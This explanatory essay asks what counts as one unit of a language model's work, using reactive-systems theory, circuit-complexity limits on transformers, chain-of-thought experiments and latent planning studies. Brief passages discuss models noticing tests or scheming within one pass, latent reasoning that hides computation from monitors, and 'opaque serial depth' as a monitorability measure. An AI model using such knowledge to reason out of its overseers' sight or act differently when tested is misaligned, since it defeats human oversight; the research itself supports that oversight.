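# What counts as one input and one output of a language model: forward pass, generation, chat session or agent run

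## Transformational and reactive systems, and how a language model runs

Computer scientists divide systems into two classes by how they interact with their surroundings. A transformational system takes a complete input, computes, returns an output and ends. The usual example is a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A reactive system's job is to keep interacting with its surroundings, so a description of it has to cover its behaviour over time. The usual example is an operating system, which runs for as long as the computer is on and responds to events from the keyboard, disks, networks and other programs in whatever order they arrive.

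A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be classed as either transformational or reactive. The answer depends on the unit, which is the stretch of the model's work that one treats as a single input followed by a single output. The four obvious candidates range from a calculation that takes a fraction of a second to a task that takes hours.

### Where the distinction comes from

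In *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, Harel and Pnueli (1985) distinguished transformational systems from reactive ones because engineers had no satisfactory way to describe the behaviour of reactive systems, a broad class. In their account, a transformational system accepts inputs, transforms them and produces outputs. A reactive system's role is to keep responding to repeated prompts from the outside world. It maintains a relationship with its environment and does not, in general, compute a function.

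Harel (2009), in *Statecharts in the Making*, recalls advising Israel Aircraft Industries in the early 1980s on the electronics of a fighter aircraft. The engineers knew in detail the algorithm that measured the distance to a target. But when Harel asked what a particular button did, somebody would have to find the answer in a two-volume specification. He would then ask whether that answer still held with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, and somebody would find a different answer in the other volume. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the customer, the air force, did not know. The distance algorithm is a transformation that takes measurements and returns a distance, which can be checked against a formula. The button's effect depends on the state of the aircraft, and therefore on what happened before the pilot pressed it.

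Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) drew a criterion from this experience in *STATEMATE*, a paper on the software tool that grew out of the work. A description of a reactive system must specify how inputs and outputs relate over time, often with deadlines, and not just which output results from a set of inputs.

The slides for Pnueli's talk *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems* (2007) include a specification for a transformational system and one for a reactive system. The first is for a program that adds up the first x odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2x − 1), and requires only that the result y equal x². For x = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The program may add the numbers one by one or multiply x by itself, and a tester needs to look only at x and the final y. The second specification is for a lift. The doors must never be open while the lift is moving, and every request for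 floor 5 must eventually bring the lift to floor 5 with its doors open. No table of inputs and final outputs can express these requirements, because "never" and "eventually" refer to the whole sequence of events.

In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) describe the main role of a reactive program as maintaining an ongoing interaction rather than producing a final result on termination. Their examples include operating systems and programs that control industrial plants. A compiler is expected to halt, but Pnueli (1977) had already observed that halting is abnormal for an operating system.

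In *Software Implementation of Synchronous Programs*, André, Boulanger and Girault use "reactive" more narrowly than Manna and Pnueli do. They keep the word for systems that must respond at a speed their environment sets, such as an autopilot. They put operating systems, which respond at their own speed, in a third class called "interactive". Manna and Pnueli's sense covers both classes and is more convenient for asking where an input ends and an output begins.

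### Five conditions for a transformational unit

Together, these sources suggest five conditions that a stretch of work must meet to count as transformational, though none of them sets out a checklist.

1. The input is complete at the start. André and colleagues define transformational programs as ones whose inputs are available when execution begins.
2. The output counts only at the end. Half a compiled program is of no use to anyone, and nothing in the outside world responds to it while the compiler is still at work.
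3. The unit ends.
4. The unit is closed: its stated input, and nothing else, fixes its output, or at least fixes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Wegner (1997) describes the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as closed in roughly this sense, since it shuts out the external world while it computes.
5. The unit leaves nothing behind that affects later units. Efroni, Harel and Cohen (2005), in *Reactive Animation*, describe transformational systems as carrying out the same prescribed work for each new set of inputs, which would not be true if the last job could change the next one.

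The list is an interpretation of the sources. André and colleagues state the conditions on complete input, final output and termination almost explicitly. Closure and the absence of leftovers are inferences from how these authors discuss black boxes and repeated work. The clause about probabilities is an addition needed for programs that draw random numbers.

Even a compiler can fail the stricter conditions. If it stamps the date into every program it produces, the same source code yields a different output tomorrow, so the compiler is not closed. Counting the clock reading as part of the input makes it closed again. A compiler may also keep the results of yesterday's work on disk. If they only make today's job faster, today's output is the same as it would have been without them. But if an outdated file ends up in today's program, yesterday's job has become an unstated input to today's.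 The last two conditions are therefore connected, because when something left behind by one unit changes the output of the next, the next unit is closed only if that leftover is counted as part of its input.

### The class depends on the boundary

The same bookkeeping has a larger consequence. Preoteasa and Tripakis (2014), in *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems*, describe a reactive system in operation as a machine that works in steps. In each step it reads its inputs, writes its outputs and updates its state. For a system without chance in it, one step is a function:

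(output, new state) = f(input, old state)

In the lift example, the input is a request from floor 5, and the old state is "standing at floor 2, doors closed". The output is a signal to the motor, and the new state is "moving up". If we count the old state as input and the new state as output, this step meets all five conditions. It has everything it needs at the start, it finishes, and it has no effects beyond those in the formula. Bolognesi's *On state-oriented vs. event-oriented thinking in formal behavioural specifications* starts from hardware with the same structure, the synchronous sequential circuit. In it, a circuit with no memory computes the output and the next state, a separate memory holds the state, and a clock starts each round.

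Engineers build safety-critical controllers this way on purpose. André and colleagues explain how compilers for one family of programming languages, used in aircraft and nuclear plants, turn a reactive program into a function that is itself transformational. Something has to call it, and it terminates. A surrounding program, which they call the execution machine, supplies a loop:

- read the inputs
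- compute the next state
- emit the outputs
- start again at the next event or the next tick of a clock

The loop gives reactive behaviour to a function that has none. It also has to keep the function's input from changing during a computation. A sensor may deliver a new value partway through, and a program that read the sensor twice could then work with two inconsistent readings. The execution machine therefore stores whatever arrives in a buffer and passes it to the function at the start of the next step, so that each step begins with its complete input.

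One can also draw the boundary around a single component. Manna and Pnueli point out that each component of a concurrent program must be studied in terms of its interaction with the others, whatever the purpose of the complete system. A compiler whose parts run concurrently and exchange messages is transformational when viewed from outside, but each part is reactive in its dealings with the others.

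The distinction still holds, because a full description of the steps is not a full description of the system. In the STATEMATE paper, the lowest-level activities may be simple input/output transformations, which the paper assumes other methods can deal with. The difficulty lies in the control that starts and stops them. Someone who knows f for the lift still can't predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon, since that depends on who presses which button and when. Treating the whole afternoon's button presses as one long input doesn't help, because that input is not complete until the afternoon is over. By then the lift has been responding to it for hours, perhaps changing which buttons people press.

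Whether a system is transformational or reactive depends on where we draw its boundary. Classifying a language model therefore requires first deciding whether the unit is a forward pass, a generation, a chat session or an agent run.

### A language model at work on one sentence

Suppose a person types "Name the largest planet." into a chatbot. The probabilities below are invented, but the procedure is the usual one.

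A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example might have five: "Name", " the", " largest", " planet" and the full stop. (Chat software also adds a few special tokens to mark where a message begins and ends, which are left out here.) Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and the model works on those numbers.

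The model is a network of layers of arithmetic. Its weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same while people use the model. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the five tokens of the question, "Jupiter" might get 0.93, "The" 0.05, and all other tokens combined 0.02.

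The forward pass ends with this list of probabilities. A short piece of ordinary code then picks a token from the list, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose it picks "Jupiter". The code appends this token to the text, which now has six tokens, and runs the network again. This time the full stop might get a probability of 0.70 and " is" 0.20. If the code picks the full stop, it runs a third pass, which might give 0.98 to the stop token, a special token that ends the process. The code picks the stop token, the loop halts, and the person reads "Jupiter."

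This whole cycle, from the prompt until something stops it, is a generation. The example took three forward passes to produce two visible tokens. A generation can end with a stop token or, on most services, when it reaches a maximum length. To save time, the program keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so later passes don't have to recompute them.

Random choice does not by itself break closure. The probability of the complete reply is the product of the probabilities along the way, 0.93 × 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.64. In general, for a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, with the stop token as the last:

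P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the code had drawn "The" first, the reply might have been "The largest planet is Jupiter." As long as nothing from outside enters the loop before it halts, the prompt determines how likely each reply is, given the weights and the rule for picking tokens, but not which reply appears.

This arrangement looks much like the controllers that André and colleagues describe, in which a loop keeps calling a function that terminates. The text so far serves as the state. But the controller's loop takes in new sensor readings at every step, whereas in plain generation the only thing added between two passes is the token the loop has just produced. Whether a system is reactive therefore depends on what comes in while the loop is running, and not only on whether it has a loop.

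Many current models write a chain of thought, which the user may not see, before they answer. The same loop generates these reasoning tokens, with one forward pass per token, so a one-word answer can take thousands of forward passes.

### From one reply to an agent run

Now the person types "And the smallest?" The model can answer this only because the input to the second generation includes the first question and reply as well as the new message. A session is a series of messages and replies that share one history in this way.

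So far the model has only produced text for a person to read. Suppose the person next asks how far away Jupiter is tonight. The weights don't contain tonight's distance, so the model has to get it from elsewhere. A harness runs around the model. It is an ordinary program that sends the model text, carries out certain requests in its output and decides whether to call it again. Developers tell the model which requests the harness can carry out and how to format them. The model might then make a tool call by generating a line that names a search function and a query, and then stop. The harness recognises the format, runs the search, appends the result to the text and starts a second generation, which writes the answer. The person sees one question and one reply, but two generations and a web search happened in between.

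A long enough series of tool calls becomes an agent run, which covers everything from an instruction to the point where the harness stops calling the model for that task. Researchers also call this an episode. Suppose the instruction is to fix a software bug, and the model makes 40 tool calls to read files, edit them and run tests. If each call ends one generation, and one more generation writes the closing report, the run has 41 generations. At 300 tokens each, and one forward pass per token, that makes 41 × 300 = 12,300 forward passes. If the person gives five such instructions in the same session, the session has 205 generations and 61,500 passes.

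| Candidate unit | Begins with | Ends with | Generations | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | the tokens so far | probabilities for the next token | part of one | 1 |
| Generation | a prompt | a stop token or a length limit | 1 | 300 |
| Agent run | an instruction | the harness's last call to the model for the task | 41 | 12,300 |
| Session of five such runs | the first message | the last reply | 205 | 61,500 |

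Every forward pass belongs to one generation, but the order of the larger units can vary. In a plain chat, each reply is a single generation and the session contains no tool calls. In the example, each message starts a run, so the session is the larger unit. A harness can also clear the history halfway through a long task and continue from a summary, so one run spans several histories.

In safety arguments, a tool is a system that returns a result and lets a person decide what to do with it. A model may well fit that description if the unit is one generation, because a person can read the text and ignore it. It may not fit if the unit is the agent run, in which the harness acted on 40 outputs without a person deciding what to do with them.

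## One forward pass: a transformer multiplying permutations

A forward pass is the smallest of the candidate units, and computer scientists can state its limits more exactly than those of the larger ones. Their usual test case is multiplying a sequence of permutations, a task simple enough to do with playing cards.

Put five cards in a row, A B C D E, and allow two moves. Move r shifts the first three cards one place to the right, with the third card going round to the front of the three. Move s does the same to the last three cards. The moves r, s, r, s then give:

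- after r: C A B D E
- after s: C A E B D
- after r: E C A B D
- after s: E C D A B

The sequence r, r, s, s contains the same moves in a different order but ends at B C D E A, so counting how often each move occurs is not enough to find the answer.

Repeated use of r and s can produce 60 of the 120 possible orders of five cards. The 60 rearrangements that produce these orders form a group called A5, so doing any two of them in a row has the same effect as one of the 60. In the word problem of A5, the input is a sequence of n of these rearrangements, one token each. The correct answer is their product, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing all of them in order. A random guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being right, or about 0.0167.

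Working through the row one element at a time takes n − 1 multiplications, and each needs the result of the one before. Several helpers can finish in fewer rounds by working at the same time, because doing r and then s is itself one rearrangement. Applying that rearrangement twice to A B C D E gives E C D A B, as before. The helpers first multiply neighbouring pairs, then multiply neighbouring results, and so on. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the row, from three for eight elements to seven for 128.

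### Why a fixed number of layers limits one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process all their input tokens in parallel. In each layer, a position can use information from every earlier position at once, but only what the layer below has already computed. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. A network with 64 layers takes 64 sequential steps whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

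Theorists make this precise by comparing the network with a circuit of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve under two restrictions. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and the depth (the longest path from an input to the output) must be the same for every input length.

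*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought can compute only functions in TC0. The basic argument is to build a small circuit for each part of each layer and join the circuits together. The number of layers is constant, so the combined circuit also has constant depth. The proofs assume that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length, which is enough to average over all positions.

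TC0 is fairly powerful. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists counting, sorting, multiplication and division among the problems it contains, along with the word problems of many groups simpler than A5. One of these word problems is finding where a dial with 60 positions ends up after a series of turns. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so adding them up gives the answer.

A5 is the smallest group that mathematicians cannot break down into pieces in which the order of multiplication makes no difference. He and colleagues rely on David Barrington's 1989 theorem that the word problem of A5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The helpers multiplying pairs form such a circuit. If one forward pass could solve the word problem of A5 at every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

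Most theorists believe that TC0 does not contain all of NC1, but nobody has proved it, and the limit on A5 depends on this conjecture. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, but that proof doesn't settle the conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow judged that it offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Theorists have proved a limit without any conjecture for a stricter model of the transformer, which uses a fixed number of bits for each stored number. The circuits that describe this model have no majority gates, and one pass cannot even tell whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

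### Why writing tokens lifts the limit

A model that may write before it answers can do as the card player did, writing the running product as a token after each element. The next pass then only has to look up the product of the latest result and the next element in a 60 × 60 multiplication table. Each pass has the same depth as before, but the model now runs n passes in sequence, each starting from the result of the last.

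How much this helps depends on how fast the chain can grow with the length of the input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays inside TC0 if its chain grows only logarithmically. If the chain can be as long as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.

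Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved in November that the gains never run out. Write CoT(r(n)) for the yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a number of reasoning steps proportional to r(n). For any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains every problem in the class on the left and at least one more. For instance, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in about n.

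The proof uses the fact that transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with modest overhead. By a classical theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time. The simulations carry this over to transformers, but only for large increases, such as from n steps to n^9. Le and colleagues extended the result to smaller increases by padding inputs with blank symbols, which turns a statement about long inputs into one about shorter inputs with more steps. The result covers an idealised transformer and does not apply when the number of steps is smaller than the input length. Unlike the limit on A5, it does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

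### The ceiling of a task

Most of these theorems concern what some transformer could do if somebody built it. He and colleagues ask what a given transformer, already trained, can still do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling(n) = highest value, over all allowed circuits C, of P[C(x) = y(x)]

Here x is a random input of length n and y(x) is the right answer. The allowed circuits are TC0 circuits with a fixed maximum depth and a fixed bound on size. Without those bounds the definition would be empty, because for any single length a big enough circuit could hold a table of all the answers.

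A shallow circuit's best possible chance of a correct answer is 1 on the dial task. On A5 it is 1/60 plus an amount that shrinks quickly as the row gets longer, so on long rows the circuit can do almost no better than guessing. Some tasks fall in between. If all 120 rearrangements of five cards are allowed, one pass can still use counting to determine whether the product is an even or an odd permutation, which halves the candidates and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/120 to 1/60.

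The same limit applies to ten passes in a row, because they make a circuit ten times as deep, but its depth still doesn't grow with the input. A single pass and a generation of fixed length are therefore in the same complexity class. Generation is more powerful only when the number of passes can grow with the input.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about this, which hold however the model was trained. By the Necessity theorem, accuracy drops to the ceiling or below if somebody replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question. For A5, the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing.

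The Depth theorem is about imitation. Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write the same kind of chain that the model writes, and let η measure how far its chains differ from the model's, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Then

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η

A model that always solves A5 has an accuracy of 1, so η must be at least 1 − 1/60, or about 0.98. This means that almost nothing a shallow circuit could produce would be mistaken for that model's chain.

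The Locality theorem concerns the final answer. The model produces it in only one more pass after the chain, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain. This is clearly possible when the chain consists of running products, because the last product is the answer.

### Small networks and open models without their chains

To test the theory, the team trained small transformers from scratch on A5. Those that learned to write out the running products were always right, at every length up to 128. When the team replaced the finished chain of products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (0.0167). Transformers that were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, reached 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and at most 0.019 without it.

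Other networks had to answer without any chain, although in training they had seen the correct running product at every position. The number of elements they could follow depended on their layers:

| Layers | Elements followed correctly in one pass | Accuracy on longer rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | collapses at 16 elements |
| 4 | about 30 | collapses at 64 elements |
| 8 | about 110 | still 0.886 at 64 elements |

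A network with eight layers can't follow 110 elements by processing one per layer, so the networks had evidently learned to combine several elements in each layer. The limit is real but not especially tight, and adding layers raises it.

The theorems do not predict some of the failures. When a chain contained only every k-th running product, accuracy stayed at chance, even though with k = 2 the chain would still grow with the input, at n/2 products, and each pass would multiply only two elements. On a group called A4 × Z5, whose ceiling is 1, the networks without a chain scored 1/4 at length 128. He and colleagues attribute this to training that did not find the right circuit, so a score below the ceiling may reflect the training rather than the task.

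This matters for their test of Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models from Alibaba. The team described the problem in words, as an object to rotate through 60 possible orientations. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3%. But the models did just as badly on the easier groups, where the theory gives no reason to expect failure, and four rotations is a very short sequence for a large network, so the result is consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it.

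The team also replaced the chains of four open reasoning models with filler on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on AIME, an American contest for strong secondary school students. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 0.52 to 0.60, to between 0.13 and 0.33, and the largest model kept the highest accuracy. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.69 on the 2025 AIME and by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME.

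Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these benchmarks, so the losses show how much these four models depended on their chains, not that no single pass could solve the problems. Cutting the chain short shows more clearly what it contributes. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B scored 13.3, 33.3 and 60.0 percent when it kept the first 25, 50 and 75 percent of its chain. The kept part already stated the answer in 15.8, 38.3 and 68.3 percent of cases, so the model mostly got a problem right when it could copy the answer. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, whereas shuffling its tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain.

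### What one pass does achieve

A5 is a deliberately awkward task, unlike most of what people ask of a model. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors) measured how much models can do when they must answer without writing any reasoning first. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and software tool use. For each model it estimated a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for the questions that the model gets right half the time.

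GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. By another measure, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions for which o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needs a chain of thought of about 1,500 tokens.

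These figures don't quite describe a single forward pass, because some of the tests require longer answers or several turns, and so many passes. Ward and colleagues report that adding such questions left the doubling time roughly unchanged. The human times are also partly estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, because only some of the questions had measured times.

These results are consistent with the theory, because the limit on A5 applies to rows that grow without end and a three-minute question has a fixed size. A person also spends much of the three minutes recalling facts or doing arithmetic that a wide network can do in parallel, and a chain of 1,500 tokens may contain fewer than 1,500 steps that each depend on the last. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like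 a test, but they doubt it is enough for long-term scheming.

Extra tokens can help even when they add no information. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Three hundred words of dummy Latin worked equally well, and so did repeating the problem. The model reads the filler in parallel, before it writes anything. According to He and colleagues, fixed filler makes the computation wider but not deeper, so it can help only with work that the network can do in parallel. This is consistent with the large losses in their own experiments. Filler is slightly better than nothing on some problems, but much worse than a chain.

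### The pass against the five conditions

Of the four candidate units, the forward pass comes closest to a textbook transformational system. All its input tokens are present at the start, and the values inside the layers don't affect the outside world while the pass is running. Unlike a generation, it always ends, because the network has a finite number of layers and can't add more.

The pass is also closed. The tokens and the weights determine the probabilities, apart from small rounding differences that depend on how the hardware groups its arithmetic. A pass does leave entries in the key-value cache but, like the compiler's saved files in the harmless case, they affect the speed of later passes and not their results.

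The "output" could mean the probabilities that a forward pass returns for the 60 candidate permutations, or the one permutation that separate code then picks as the product of the row. If a well-calibrated network has failed to compute the product, it gives each candidate a probability of about 1/60, and anyone who sees that list can tell that the pick will be a guess. A reader who sees only the picked permutation can't tell, because it looks as definite as a correct answer.

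The forward pass is therefore a function from text to probabilities. Producing text also requires a rule for choosing tokens from those probabilities, and people can change that rule without changing the model.

### When one pass is not one token

So far each pass has produced exactly one token. Several techniques break that match, mostly to save time.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens, say four. The large model then processes all four in one pass, which gives the large model's probabilities at each position. Suppose the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gives it probability q. Ordinary code keeps the token if p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q.

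For the question about the largest planet, the large model gave "Jupiter" 0.93, "The" 0.05 and everything else 0.02. Suppose the small model gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and treat "everything else" as one token. When the small model drafts "Jupiter", the code always keeps it. It keeps a drafted "The" one time in three and a drafted "everything else" two times in five. It therefore rejects the drafted token with probability 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, and then picks from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did, here only "Jupiter". The total for "Jupiter" is 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93, the same as in the large model. After a rejection the code discards the rest of the draft, so one pass of the large model can yield one to five tokens. The reader gets replies sooner, with the same distribution as from the large model alone.

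Multi-token prediction puts the drafting inside the large model. Developers add output layers that guess the tokens two, three or more places ahead in the same pass, and these guesses can then serve as the draft. (Whether ordinary models already prepare for later tokens is a separate question.)

Diffusion language models don't generate text from left to right. A common type starts with a row of blanks and fills in many positions at a time over a series of passes, so one pass contributes to many tokens and one token can depend on many passes. He et al. point out that if the number of passes doesn't grow with the input, the same ceiling applies, and a diffusion model can only guess on long A5 rows. If the number does grow, the successive drafts serve the same purpose as the chain.

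A model can also run many passes without producing a token. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal numbers straight into the next pass instead of turning them into text. Each pass still builds on the earlier ones, but a person monitoring the model has no text to read between passes.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report how much room their models have for this. It uses a quantity called opaque serial depth, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced: the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't go through something a person could read. For a standard transformer it is roughly

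layers × (4 × log₂ of the vector size + log₂ of the text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The vector size is how many numbers the network keeps for each token. Take 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. The depth is 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504, and doubling the length of the text adds only 64.

If the model reasons in ordinary text, this is also the depth of an entire generation, because each written token ends one opaque path and starts another. If the same network fed its internal state back 1,000 times before writing anything, the depth would be about 5.5 million. Redwood Research found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Outsiders can't calculate the depth of closed models. The reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, and Redwood Research says the cause is unclear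 but could be greater depth.

For models of this kind, the next readable output is a more useful boundary than the end of a forward pass, which is no longer a natural one.

### What a person can do with a single pass

A few products stop after one pass and return the probabilities. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, which returns a probability for every possible answer and writes no chain. It is intended for classification, routing, extraction and guardrails (filters that check what goes into or comes out of another model). A reasoning model would run hundreds of passes on such tasks to write a chain that adds nothing. A support desk could give a model like Jev an email and get back "billing" 0.90, "technical fault" 0.07 and "other" 0.03. The staff could then read for themselves any message whose top score is below 0.80.

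One forward pass can also check a calculation that it could not have carried out. Given 128 permutations and a chain of all their running products, it can check in parallel that each product equals the previous one multiplied by the next permutation, and report whether every step is correct. This works only if the chain has no long gaps. If the chain gives only the final product, checking it in one pass is as hard as solving the original problem.

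Whether the pass is a tool in the safety sense depends on who or what receives the numbers. The support worker who reads the three scores and picks a department is using a tool. A guardrail that blocks a message as soon as a score passes 0.5 acts on the same kind of output without a person deciding at that moment.

In principle, a person could also run the loop by reading each list of probabilities, choosing a token and starting the next pass. The bug fix in the earlier example took 12,300 passes, so at ten seconds per choice it would take a person about 34 hours.

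## Whether a model computes for more than the next token

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" if "accountant" will follow it, or "a" if "bookkeeper" will. A forward pass returns probabilities only for the next token, so a pass that favours "an" because "accountant" will follow has to work out the noun while predicting the article.

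If passes often do this, some of their computation serves later passes, which counts against the single pass as the natural unit.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Later passes can use the internal numbers that the network computed at earlier positions. Several teams had already shown that these numbers can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one fairly well. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes things at one position that are useless there but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same results happen to be useful in later passes.

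To separate the two, they changed the training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The loss at position 20 depends on the pass at position 20, but also on the earlier passes whose results it reads. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and θᵢ for the weights as the network uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, but their effects can be counted separately.) Ordinary training follows the sum of

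∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for all j ≥ i

The terms with j > i reward a pass for helping later ones. Myopic training drops them and keeps only the terms with j = i. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training doesn't reward it for computing anything there that would be useful later.

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which it helps to compute things ahead of time. At each position, a small two-layer network read a random number x and a switch. It had to return x if the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it was on. Such a network can easily compute one sine at each position and add them up later, but computing all ten at once is hard.

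The ordinary networks learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave each sine about a one in ten chance of ever being needed. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

Models trained on ordinary text did much less computation for later tokens. A 124-million-weight model with the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not look back at earlier tokens reached 5.33. Looking back therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, or 94% as much, with myopic training, so most of the useful information at this size was breadcrumbs.

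Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia, a family of open models, using versions with up to 2.8 billion weights. The gap between the two widened with model size. They started from models that had already been trained the ordinary way and used sequences of only 64 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about preparation over longer distances.

They also found evidence, in a test on multiplication, that a model uses filler tokens by pre-caching. This would fit the gain Claude Opus 4.5 got from 300 irrelevant numbers placed after a problem. The model doesn't have to output any of the answer at those positions, so any useful computation there is for later tokens.

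### Planning for "accountant"

Information about a later word can be present in a model without affecting what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) show this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They asked models to continue a short story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a small classifier to guess the animal from the model's internal state before the sentence began. For one model, Llama-3 8B, the classifier did well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false guesses. They then replaced the internal state at the last token of the prompt with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the animal from that other prompt appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

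Their definition of latent planning therefore concerns causes. An internal representation of a word must meet two conditions:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to write that word later than the next token.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write words that prepare the way for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called. Writing "an accountant" requires backward planning as well, because the model has to choose "an" to fit the word it plans to write after it.

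Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". All the models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. The 4-billion model got some of the "an" cases right, the 8-billion model got more, and the 14-billion model got more than 80%.

The smaller models failed even though they could find the second word. In a similar test, a text mentioned five dogs, four of which had left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Small models wrote "are 1 dog", so they got the number right but had not used it to choose the verb.

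To look for the cause, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate a layer's activity into a long list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", before the article, and they activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

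The researchers then changed these planning features directly. Setting them to zero in cases a model had answered correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases it had answered incorrectly made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. These changes had little effect when the answer was "a", probably because "a" is the more common article, so a model predicts it by default and uses the noun only to switch to "an".

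The accounting features seem to promote "an" through an intermediate step, rather than simply favouring it as an associated word. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only the direct influence remained, the effects became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as good. Their dog example addresses the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, since "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed expression.

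The models also seem to have learned to plan for particular common constructions, rather than wherever planning would help. On a Spanish version of the test, with "el" and "la", no model found more than 60% of the cases that needed "la", and changing the planning features had almost no effect.

### Planning for a rhyme

An article is only one word away from its noun. But rhyming couplets test planning over a whole line, because the last word has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it sensibly.

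The best-known example comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, which Hanna and Ameisen summarise. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a "rabbit" feature that was active before the model wrote that word. When they changed the planned word, the model ended the line differently, which shows forward planning, and also changed the words leading up to the ending, which shows backward planning.

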